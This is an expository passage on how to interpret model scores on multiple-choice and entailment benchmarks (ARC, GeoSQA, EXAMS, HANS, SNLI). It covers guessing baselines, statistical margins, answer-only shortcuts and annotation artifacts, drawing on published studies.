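One philosophy question shows how adding probabilities across passages can produce a wrong answer. It asks what relativism in ethics holds, and the right answer is that there is no absolute good and evil. The search returned two passages. One contained only the words "Moral relativism", and the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.24 and the opposite view, that a single moral law is valid for all, 0.45. The other passage explained relativism, and the model gave the right answer 0.41 and the wrong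 one 0.28. The totals were 0.65 for the right answer and 0.73 for the wrong one, so the model chose wrongly because of the uninformative passage.

The model scored 42.23% overall, compared with 24.89% for random guessing. It had scored 61.55% on English RACE questions held back from training. Its margin over guessing therefore fell by a little over half, from about 37 points on RACE to 17 on the Bulgarian exams, which were in a different language, covered different subjects, and didn't come with a ready-made passage.

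The margin depended heavily on the search. With the same trained model, the first search set-up gave only 29.62%, which alone would have suggested that transfer had almost failed. Matching the query against two more versions of the article text raised the score to 39.35%. After some further adjustments, dividing Wikipedia into paragraphs instead of short overlapping windows brought it to 42.23%. Hardalov and colleagues compared the set-ups on the test questions themselves, so their best figure is probably a little too high.

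Geography was the hardest subject. The model answered 35.62% of the geography questions correctly in the best overall set-up and 38.73% in the set-up that worked best for geography. Both scores are well above guessing, but these questions lack GeoSQA's long scenarios and diagrams. The online history quizzes were the easiest, at 49.27%. Hardalov and colleagues think this is because the quizzes rely more on matching words than on reasoning.

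A larger team that included Hardalov followed this with *EXAMS* (2020), a collection of 24,143 high-school exam questions in 16 languages and 24 subjects, from physics to forestry. Its main model was XLM-R, which was pretrained on 100 languages and is about three times the size of multilingual BERT. The program again searched Wikipedia in the language of the question. On the 13,510 test questions, guessing would score 25.9%, and search alone scored 29.5%. XLM-R scored 39.1% after fine-tuning on RACE alone. Its scores ranged from 33.9% in Polish, where every question was about the rules and practice of particular occupations, to 45.9% in Macedonian.

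The team then fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 English science questions, including ARC's, which raised its score on the ARC Challenge Set from 45.9% to 51.2% but added only half a point on *EXAMS*. Most of these questions were for primary-school science, while *EXAMS* covers high-school subjects that include history, philosophy and economics. Further training on about 8,000 questions from *EXAMS* itself brought its *EXAMS* score to 42.0%, though physics and chemistry remained especially difficult. When the team withheld the Wikipedia text from the fully trained model, the score fell to 32.8%, so the model did benefit from what the search found.

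These scores would be poor marks for a pupil, but they show that a model trained on a reading benchmark can score above chance on exams in another language. Huang and colleagues also used BERT, so the type of network alone cannot explain the contrast with GeoSQA. The training task may matter more, because RACE requires a model to choose among options, as an exam does, while XNLI and DuReader do not. But the studies also differ in language, search method and kinds of question, and none of them varied only the training task.

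## What score does guessing earn, and when does a result differ from it?

A program that picks one of k options at random is right with probability 1/k, so on four-option questions it scores 25% on average. The answer key makes no difference. Even if every right answer were option C, a program choosing evenly among four options would pick C a quarter of the time. When the number of options varies, the guessing baseline is the average of these probabilities. With n questions, of which question i has k<sub>i</sub> options,

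baseline = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/k<sub>i</sub>.

ARC's Challenge test set has 1,172 questions, of which 1,165 have exactly four options, according to Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) in *Artifacts or Abduction*. If four of the other seven have three options and three have five, the formula gives an expected guessing score of (1,165/4 + 4/3 + 3/5) / 1,172 = 25.02%, the baseline that Clark and colleagues report.

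ARC's partial credit for ties equals what a program would earn on average by breaking the tie at random. The rule therefore leaves expected scores unchanged but reduces the variation due to luck. A program that declares all the options tied on every question always scores 25.02%, while one that picks at random scores a little above or below that.

The baseline drops quickly as options multiply. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, built 385 law questions in which the options are different verdicts on the same five statements. Five statements allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 verdicts, so the same question can come with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options, and guessing earns 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.1%. A raw score of 40% means something different in each case. The rescaled score puts them on one footing:

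rescaled score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The rescaled score is 0 for guessing and 1 for answering every question correctly. The formula assumes that a program knows a share r of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then r + (1 − r)/k, where k is the number of options, and solving for r gives the rescaled score. An accuracy of 40% becomes 20% with four options and 38% with 32. The assumption is crude, because a pupil may know enough to rule out some options without knowing the answer. A pupil who can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average, which gives a rescaled score of one third, even though the pupil knows none of the answers.

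### How far luck can move a score

Each guess is worth one point with probability p and nothing otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent guesses has a variance n times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the baseline. For the ARC Challenge Set, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,172), or 1.26 percentage points, which gives the 2.5-point margin that Clark and colleagues quote. Scores between about 22.5% and 27.5% are therefore near chance. If all 4,110 GeoSQA questions are counted, the standard error is 0.68 points and the margin is 1.3 points.

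| Result | Questions | Score (%) | Distance from baseline, in standard errors | Rescaled score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEM, all ARC test questions | 3,548 | 48.4 | +32 | 31 |
| DGEM, ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 27.11 | +1.7 | 2.8 |
| Search with the ARC Corpus, ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 20.26 | −3.8 | −6.3 |
| PMI with textbooks, GeoSQA | 4,110 (assumed) | 26.22 | +1.8 | 1.6 |
| BERT (reading) with scenario and Wikipedia, GeoSQA | 4,110 (assumed) | 23.01 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

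A system can score near chance and still be able to answer some of the questions. Given its margin of error, DGEM's Challenge score is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 29.6%, which a system would reach by answering about 6% of the questions without guessing and guessing on the rest. On a test of this length, a system with a true accuracy of 27.5% would fail to score significantly above chance about half the time. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions.

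The GeoSQA margin assumes that all 4,110 questions were scored, because Huang and colleagues do not state how many they used. Search with the textbooks is reported at 25.24%, but no whole number of right answers out of 4,110 gives that score, since 1,037 would give 25.23% and 1,038 would give 25.26%. A smaller test set would not explain the figures either. With Wikipedia, PMI scored 25.19% and DIIN 25.20%, and two different whole counts can be that close only if there are more than 5,000 questions. Partial credit for ties could explain the figures, as could averaging over several runs or scoring the methods on different questions. If far fewer than 4,110 questions were scored, luck could account for larger differences from the guessing score. On a fifth of the questions, for example, the margin would be 3 points, and every GeoSQA score would fall inside it.

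### The best of many guesses

About one guesser in twenty scores outside a 95% margin, so one or two of 24 guessers should do so. On GeoSQA, two of the 24 scores fall outside the margin of 1.3 points, both below it. The highest score, PMI's 26.22%, is just inside. A margin for one guesser is too narrow for judging the highest of 24 scores, because the best of many guessers usually scores above chance by luck.

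Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t results with the best of t random guessers. Let F(m) be the probability that one guesser gets at most m questions right. All t guessers, if independent, stay at or below m with probability F(m)<sup>t</sup>. The best of them therefore gets exactly m right with probability F(m)<sup>t</sup> − F(m − 1)<sup>t</sup>, and the maximum random baseline is the expected score of the best guesser:

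maximum random baseline = (1/n) Σ<sub>m</sub> m [ F(m)<sup>t</sup> − F(m − 1)<sup>t</sup> ].

On four-option questions, the ordinary baseline is the 25% expected from a single random guesser. If 24 guessers each answer 4,110 such questions, the best of them is expected to score about 26.3%, slightly above the best score on GeoSQA, 26.22%. The best of the 24 would match or exceed that score about 58% of the time.

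The 24 published scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, close to the 0.68 expected from independent guessers. The methods were not really independent, since they answered the same questions and most of them read much the same retrieved sentences. This makes the effective number of tries smaller than 24 and the expected best score a little lower. Even so, the published scores would be hard to distinguish from random numbers.

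Yauney and Mimno considered a different kind of repetition, trying many prompts on the same questions. A prompt is the input that gives a large language model, the type of system behind today's chatbots, a new task through instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Small changes to a prompt can change the score a great deal, so researchers try many and often report the best score. On 100 two-option questions, the best of only ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average that much.

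To see how often this matters, they ran six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to make the tasks harder for them, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. They tried up to 200 choices of worked examples per task and kept the best score. Of 288 such scores, 255 beat the ordinary baseline but only 199 beat the maximum random baseline, so 22% of the apparent successes were no better than the luckiest random guesser's score. The share was smaller, from 3.3% to 9.8%, in other groups' published results, where the models performed better.

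Yauney and Mimno also found that prompts that beat the stricter maximum baseline were more likely to beat guessing on new questions than prompts that beat only the ordinary one. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task's questions and tested it on the rest. The stricter baseline missed some successes, and its predictions were correct slightly less often overall (79% against 82%). Readers can apply it only if they know t, the number of prompts tried. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 that used prompts with examples, three reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of the three gave the number tried.

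### Scores below chance

A program that knows nothing scores 25%, so a score well below that must have a cause other than ignorance. ARC's search solver scored 20.26%. Luck is an unlikely cause, because a guesser would score that far from 25% only about once in 6,000 tries. The filter that produced the Challenge Set is a far more likely one.

A below-chance score can help a guesser beat chance. The search solver scored 20.26%, so striking out its choice and guessing among the other three options would score (100 − 20.26)/3, or 26.6%. The two solvers that defined the Challenge Set would be far more useful, because their choices there are almost always wrong. A program that reran them on the original web corpus, struck out their choices and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time where the two had agreed and half the time where they had differed. Either rate is higher than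 any score in Clark and colleagues' table and takes no knowledge of science, so 25% is too low a baseline for anyone who knows how the set was built.

It is less clear whether GeoSQA's lowest score, 23.01%, differs from guessing. The probability that guessing would produce a score at least that far from 25% is 0.0032, or about 1 in 310. But there were 24 tests, and the usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by the number of tests. This gives 0.077, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. After the correction, a GeoSQA score would have to be below about 22.9% or above about 27.1% to count as different from guessing.

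The two lowest scores, 23.01% and 23.66%, are a little suspicious, though, because both come from the reading model with the scenario in its passage, run with different corpora. If exam writers had built wrong options from words in the scenario, a model that marks stretches of the scenario would tend to match those options. Huang and colleagues published no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

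### What the options give away

The 1/k baseline is the expected score of a guesser who ignores both the question and the options. A pupil who reads only the options can do better. If the options are luster, mass, weight and hardness, for example, mass and weight are so alike that neither is likely to be the one right answer, which leaves an even chance between the other two.

A cruder habit, such as always choosing the same option, can also raise a score. If a test puts 30% of its right answers at C, always answering C earns 30%. Shuffling the options removes this advantage but not the habit. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that language models choose by position when they cannot decide by content. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, estimate position preference separately from ability, using the answers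 of 189 models to 31,554 questions.

Length is another giveaway, since a right answer often needs qualifications that a wrong one can do without. The makers of *EgoTools* (2026), a video benchmark with eight options per question, check for it with the formula

z = (L<sub>ans</sub> − μ<sub>dist</sub>) / σ<sub>dist</sub>,

where L<sub>ans</sub> is the length of the right answer, and μ<sub>dist</sub> and σ<sub>dist</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the distractors' lengths. They rewrote options until z lay between −1.5 and 1.5 for every question and averaged about −0.15, so that always picking the longest option should gain little.

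Nobody can list every such cue in advance, but an answer-only baseline tests for them all at once by giving a model the options without the question. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, did this for Aristo, a later system from the institute that built ARC, using test questions from ARC and New York's exams. One of Aristo's component models scored 35% when it saw only the options, and 38% after they retrained it for that task. They took this as reassurance that the answers are hard to guess, and it is low compared with Aristo's full scores. But 38% on about 4,200 test questions is about 19 standard errors above 25%. A model can therefore score significantly above 1/k without seeing the question, so beating 1/k cannot by itself show that a model has used it.

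How well a model can score from the answer options alone depends on the model as well as the test. When Balepur and colleagues trained T5, a language model from 2019, on ARC's options alone, it scored close to the baseline. The same model reached 72.1% on the options of HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which people wrote the right answers and a program generated the wrong ones. ARC's exam questions seem to contain few wording cues that a smaller model can learn. Larger models did better on ARC's options, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to their greater knowledge of the world.

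Their main experiment used four such models, among them LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters. Each model saw a few worked examples and then only the answer options. These came from three tests: the ARC Challenge Set, HellaSwag and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter.

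Balepur and colleagues then tested three possible reasons. To check whether the models had memorised the test exactly, they showed them the question with the options left blank, or with the right answer printed four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none clearly did. They also had the models judge each option by itself. The models did worse this way on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four options together, so they were probably comparing options. Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. In 43 ARC cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, its question had the same meaning as the original 42% of the time.

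### Does answer-only success discredit a test?

Newer models get further. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models the options of 1,000 ARC questions. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of that year, picked the right one 55.7% of the time. That is more than twice what guessing earns and, without the question, more than double DGEM's score on the Challenge Set *with* it. (They do not say how many of their 1,000 questions came from the Challenge Set, so the comparison is loose.)

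In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a revision in which a language model wrote extra distractors to bring the number of options to ten. The extra options lowered the guessing baseline from 25% to 10%, but the model's score rose slightly, presumably because machine-written distractors are easy to tell from the originals.

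Chandak and colleagues blame the multiple-choice format. It tests whether a model can tell a right answer from wrong ones, which is easier than producing an answer, and people mostly use language models to produce answers. They propose removing the options, letting the model write freely, and having a second model compare its response with the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the free answers. The multiple-choice version agreed poorly with that check, mostly because it gave credit to models that could not produce the answer. They concede that a model able to exploit the options does not necessarily do so when it also has the question.

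The low agreement does not show why a model picked the right option. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models owe their rank to using the options alone. They assembled 820 questions in pairs from six question sets, including ARC. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but opposite answers. A rule that looks only at the options will choose the same one both times, so it scores 50%. If some models owed their rank to the options, they should have dropped in the ranking on this set, but the order of the twelve models barely changed. Kendall's τ, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. This is good evidence about rankings, but if all twelve models relied on the options to the same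 degree, that could raise all their scores on the original questions without changing the order.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found that a model given no video still scored well above chance on six video benchmarks. They then had three systems watch the videos and reason without the answer options, which they showed only for the final choice. In all 18 comparisons, the system scored within 3.5 points of its result with the options visible from the start. So the options did little to guide the search for evidence, though they could still help with the final choice.

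Researchers also disagree about whether answering without the question is a fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 of the explanations that models wrote while choosing among ARC's options. Some of the reasoning was shallow. For a question about what best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, one model, seeing only the options, chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy failed. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements such as spiders eating grass, or inferred what the question must have been. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its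 answer, and the researchers' three checks give only weak evidence that they do.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction by counting a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% had a shortcut in this sense. On ARC, too, models could answer many questions from the options alone, but fewer had a shortcut. ARC's shortcut questions were also no easier for models that saw the whole question, since ten models averaged 85% on them and 88% on the others.

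The rule can misclassify memorization as honest reasoning, because a model could also reconstruct a question from its options if that question was in its training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) instead treats reconstruction as a sign that models may already have learned the benchmarks. The strongest of the twelve current models it tested rebuilt about 25% of hidden medical exam questions from their four options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found no word-for-word matches among the ARC questions their models inferred, but they could not rule out leakage, since a model can reproduce a memorized question in different words. Testing models on questions written after their training ended would distinguish memorization from reasoning better than any analysis of old questions.

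## What had the models learned from their benchmarks?

The models had partly learned shortcuts. A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right label in a dataset without the skill the dataset is meant to test. For example, if people who write contradictions for a dataset often use the word "not", a model can label many contradictions correctly by detecting "not", regardless of the premise. Training makes the right labels more probable, and a cue that works on most examples does this as well as understanding both sentences would. The cue also raises the test score, because the same people wrote the held-out test examples with the same habits.

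Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that people given little guidance tend to write simple items that a reader can answer by matching words. The workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI only had to write one hypothesis for each label, and those who wrote SQuAD saw one good and one bad example.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

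A model doesn't need the premise if the hypothesis alone reveals the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses only. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, while always choosing the most common label scores 34.3% and 35.4%, respectively.

The words that give away each label reflect how the workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses contain vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors", since making a caption vaguer is a safe way to keep it true. Neutral ones add a purpose or an adjective that the premise doesn't support. Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no", as well as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Some of these patterns may come from the example in the workers' instructions,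 which included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues then called a test pair Easy if their classifier got it right and Hard if not. They retrained three entailment models whose designs other researchers also tried on the science exams. The table gives the models' accuracy on MultiNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data.

| Model | Exam set | All pairs (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
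|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | ARC | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | GeoSQA | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | GeoSQA | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. But the models' Hard scores show some skill beyond that, because they are above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, and the hypothesis-only classifier gets every Hard pair wrong. More than a third of ESIM's right answers were on Hard pairs. Some Easy pairs can also be solved by sound reasoning, such as knowing that a dog is an animal.

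The size of the problem varies widely between datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six. Careless workers can't be the whole cause, because the model scored 86.6% on a set that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations. That was higher than the best published model that saw both texts. But on SciTail, the source of the ARC models' training data, the hypothesis-only model scored only 66.6%, against 60.0% for guessing the most common label. The same hypothesis can appear in SciTail with several premises. Giveaway hypotheses therefore explain less about the ARC models than about the GeoSQA models trained on XNLI.

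The evidence for LCQMC, the set of Chinese question pairs, is indirect. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study that found selection bias in six datasets for comparing sentences, and LCQMC's task is also to compare sentences.

A model doesn't necessarily use a cue just because the data contains it. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete MultiNLI pairs and tested them without the premise. BERT scored 35.5%, no better than always giving one label, while one older recurrent network scored 45.2%. BERT may therefore have depended less on the hypothesis than the older network did. But BERT had never seen a pair without a premise in training, and it may have given every such input the same label.

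Chinese data have the same weakness. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) built *OCNLI*, an entailment dataset, from original Chinese texts instead of translations. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 64.3% on it, against 38.1% for always choosing the most common label. They also tested a BERT model that, like one of the GeoSQA models, was trained on XNLI's Chinese data. It scored 77.3% on hypotheses that students wrote under instructions matching MultiNLI's. It scored 65.8% when students had to write three hypotheses per label and could use a negation word in only one of their three contradictions. A writer's third hypothesis is often harder than the first, which accounts for part of the drop. But even on first hypotheses alone, the model scored 74.0% without the limit on negation and 68.4% with it, so some of its accuracy on ordinary test pairs probably came from negation words.

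Researchers still run tests of this kind. A 2025 test gave GPT-5 only the answer options from ARC, although the models' explanations in that test cited knowledge more often than surface cues.

### Treating shared words as support

Removing the premise can't reveal a cue that depends on both texts. In MultiNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so the rule holds for 89% of these pairs. About half of the exceptions have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can label those correctly by using negation as a second cue while still relying on word overlap.

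McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to check whether models judge entailment by shared words. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, and every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. In half of the pairs the premise supports the hypothesis, as when "The lawyer was advised by the actor" is paired with "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it does not, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer" is paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors". A model that relies on shared words will get the first half right and the second half wrong.

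The unsupported hypotheses come in three types. Some rearrange the premise's words, some copy consecutive words from it ("The lawyer danced", from "The senator near the lawyer danced"), and some copy a whole clause ("The actor slept", from a sentence that begins "If the actor slept"). Guessing would score 50% on each type.

| Model trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI test (%) | HANS, supported (%) | Unsupported: rearranged (%) | Unsupported: copied stretch (%) | Unsupported: copied clause (%) |
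|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

These scores are so far below 50% that the models must have been following a rule that gives the wrong answer. Online workers found HANS hard too, but they made errors about equally often on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the supported pairs and 77% of the unsupported ones right. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

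The errors came more from the training data than from the networks. BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, although other research had shown that it can track the subject of a sentence. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT and ESIM scored almost 100% on HANS. Decomposable Attention still scored only 26% on unsupported rearrangements because its design ignores word order. The improvement was also somewhat narrow. When one training run left out supported passive sentences, BERT got all of those in the test wrong, probably because every passive it had trained on was unsupported.

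GeoSQA's entailment models learned from Chinese text, so a Chinese version of HANS is more relevant to them than the English original. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wrote one with 1,941 pairs for *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on XNLI's Chinese data and then tested it on these pairs. It got 99.7% of the supported pairs right but only 45.8% of the unsupported ones.

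A second test in the same study changed one word in a sentence. When the new word was a synonym, the XNLI-trained model correctly chose entailment 99.8% of the time. When it was an antonym, so that a "relatively big" disagreement over local budgets became "relatively small", the model correctly chose contradiction only 52.3% of the time. Training on OCNLI instead raised the antonym score to 71.8% but lowered the synonym score to 73.7%. That model was less likely to label similar sentences as equivalent, but it was not much better at distinguishing the changes that matter from those that don't. Exam questions often depend on such changes, as in ARC's rocket question, where the right option and its reverse contain the same words.

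### Distracting sentences in a passage

Reading-comprehension models did better on the missing-text test, at least on SQuAD. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on data with the useful information removed from either the questions or the passages. On SQuAD, a leading model's score fell from 79.1 F1 with both intact to 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Removing text lowered scores much less on some other benchmarks. On a fill-in-the-blank benchmark built from children's books, a network scored 55.7% on verbs without the story and 52.5% with it.

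SQuAD's good result rules out cues that lie in the question or the passage alone, but it doesn't rule out a model that uses both to look for the sentence most like the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this habit by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Their program changed some of the words in a question, added a made-up answer, and turned the result into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

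When a sentence was added to the passage, the average score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 F1. BiDAF, which Clark and colleagues later adapted for ARC, fell from 75.5 to 34.3. This was a harsh test that used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most. With one sentence picked at random, BiDAF still fell to 45.7, while human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. The added sentences were much like those in BiDAF's paragraph on ARC that a search engine had found for the wrong options.

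*DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar test built from Chinese passages. According to one passage, people used to think that the thread for tying rice dumplings came from hemp leaves, but it actually comes from palm trees. When asked where the thread comes from, BERT chose hemp leaves, which the passage mentions closer to the words used in the question. BERT gave exactly the right span for 67.7% of ordinary questions but only 16.8% of these trap questions. The second figure exaggerates the weakness, because Tang and colleagues kept a trap question only if one of two other models had failed it, much as Clark and colleagues had selected ARC's Challenge Set. But scores within the set also fell as the trap's wording became more similar to the question's, which selection alone doesn't explain.

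### Losses between benchmarks for the same task

A model that had learned entailment in general should do well on any entailment benchmark. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, and also tested them on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs generated automatically from descriptions of photos and videos. The table shows results for two of the six.

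| Trained on | Tested on | ESIM (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9 | 55.0 |

Always choosing the most common label scores about 57% on SICK, according to Poliak and colleagues' figures, so ESIM and BERT did no better there than this baseline. SNLI and SICK both describe everyday scenes, so a model's accuracy can drop to the level of a trivial baseline even when the subject stays the same and no search engine or exam format is involved. However, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK seems to use a stricter, more logical definition of contradiction than SNLI, so some of the apparent errors may come from applying SNLI's definition.

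BERT lost much less accuracy than ESIM when moved between SNLI and MultiNLI, and later models did even better. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose writers tried to fool a trained model. RoBERTa scored 83.5% on SNLI and about 86% on MultiNLI after training only on that dataset's roughly 163,000 pairs. A stronger pretrained model and harder training data can therefore keep transfer losses fairly small.

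BERT trained on XNLI's Chinese data scored 66.7% on *OCNLI*, well above the 38.1% for the most common label. It is hard to say how much of that score came from comparing the two texts, since a model trained on *OCNLI*'s hypotheses alone scored nearly as high. XNLI's Chinese labels may also have taught the model some errors. When Hu and colleagues had five annotators relabel Chinese examples from XNLI's development set, their majority vote matched the official label only 67% of the time, compared with at least 88% for *OCNLI*'s own pairs. People had translated those XNLI examples, and the machine-translated training pairs are unlikely to be better.

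*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019) describes a reading-comprehension competition in which span-selecting models had to answer questions from data unlike their training data. In a test closer to an exam, Tang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ordinary DuReader questions, then gave it 1,152 educational questions in Chinese, each with a passage that contained the answer. It found the exact answer to 71.2% of ordinary test questions, but only 19.9% of those in mathematics, 37.5% in chemistry and 44.3% on language, and still 69.6% on the remaining educational topics. Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and chemistry to the rarity of those topics in the training data. They give no separate score for geography. Because geography texts are mostly prose, a DuReader model might have handled geography passages that contained the answers, but GeoSQA did not provide any.

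### How shared words could lead to chance scores

A link between these shortcuts and the exam results is plausible, but it is an inference. Suppose that an entailment model's score for option a depends on two things:

e(a) = u·O<sub>a</sub> + v·S<sub>a</sub>.

The model learns a weight u for O<sub>a</sub>, the share of the statement's words that also occur in the retrieved text, and a weight v for S<sub>a</sub>, how far that text supports the statement. In MultiNLI, O<sub>a</sub> and S<sub>a</sub> tend to rise together, so a model can do well with a large u and a small v.

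This connection does not hold in the exam procedure. The statements for a question's four options share most of their words, and the search engine has looked for sentences containing the rest, so O<sub>a</sub> is high for both right and wrong options. In an example with invented numbers, each statement has ten words, u = 1 and v = 0.05. If the text for the right option contains seven of the words and fully supports the statement, the score is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. If the text for a wrong option contains eight of the words and gives no support, the score is 0.80. The wrong option wins because of one extra matching word, and such differences have little to do with which option is right.

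GeoSQA's long joined premises will contain many of the words in any of the four statements, which should make the problem worse.

The exam scores fit this account. Like plain search, which matches shared words, entailment models did far better on ARC's Easy Set than on its Challenge Set or on GeoSQA. But a model that read perfectly could produce the same pattern if the search supplying its sentences found useful ones only for the Easy questions.

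An experiment could separate the two explanations. Science teachers would write one sentence for each answer option. Each sentence would share the same number of words with its option's statement, but only the sentence for the right option would support it. Good readers should then score far above 25%, while models that rely on shared words should stay close to it. The teachers could next add irrelevant matching words to the sentences for the wrong options. If the models then chose those options more often, that would show that they rely on shared words and don't just read poorly. Finally, researchers could retrain the models with HANS-like pairs, which worked well for BERT and ESIM, and see whether the exam scores rose.

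### The case against shortcuts as the main cause

The models could have scored near chance on the exam questions even if they had learned no shortcuts. In the polluting-factory question, a textbook sentence about wind and smoke supports none of the four sites unless it is combined with the map, so even a perfect entailment model could not choose a site from that sentence alone. The word-association solver also scored near chance on GeoSQA, and it had no entailment training that could have taught it a shortcut.

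Models can also learn shortcuts alongside real skill. *AmericasNLI* (2021), an entailment benchmark for languages with very little training data, includes its own hypothesis-only test. Most models beat chance on it, but nearly all of those trained on English or on translated data did better when they were also given the premise.

Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, directly tested the knowledge of BERT-type models trained on multiple-choice science questions. They used a dictionary and WordNet, a database of word meanings, to generate new questions about definitions and categories, such as what kind of thing "arrival" or "counting" is, designed to keep simpler models from solving them using surface cues. Without any training on these questions, the science models could beat an older kind of network trained on them, in one case by 26 points. But their knowledge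 was uneven. On questions about more specific kinds of a thing, accuracy fell by 8 to 15 points when the answer lay two steps down the hierarchy instead of one. It fell by 14 to 44 points when models had to answer several related questions correctly to get credit for a concept.

The argument about shared words is also weaker for ARC than for GeoSQA. ARC's entailment models trained on SciTail, where many premises share words with the hypothesis without supporting it, so their training discouraged reliance on shared words. DGEM clearly beat a simple word-overlap model on SciTail, so it had learned more than word overlap, and the way the Challenge Set was selected can explain much of its low score there. The GeoSQA models had no such training, and in the Chinese tests, models trained on the same XNLI data relied heavily on word overlap. Shortcuts are therefore more likely to have contributed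 to the GeoSQA scores than to the ARC scores, although the GeoSQA models could have scored the same without shortcuts if the sentences they were given supported none of the options.

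## What later raised scores on the same questions?

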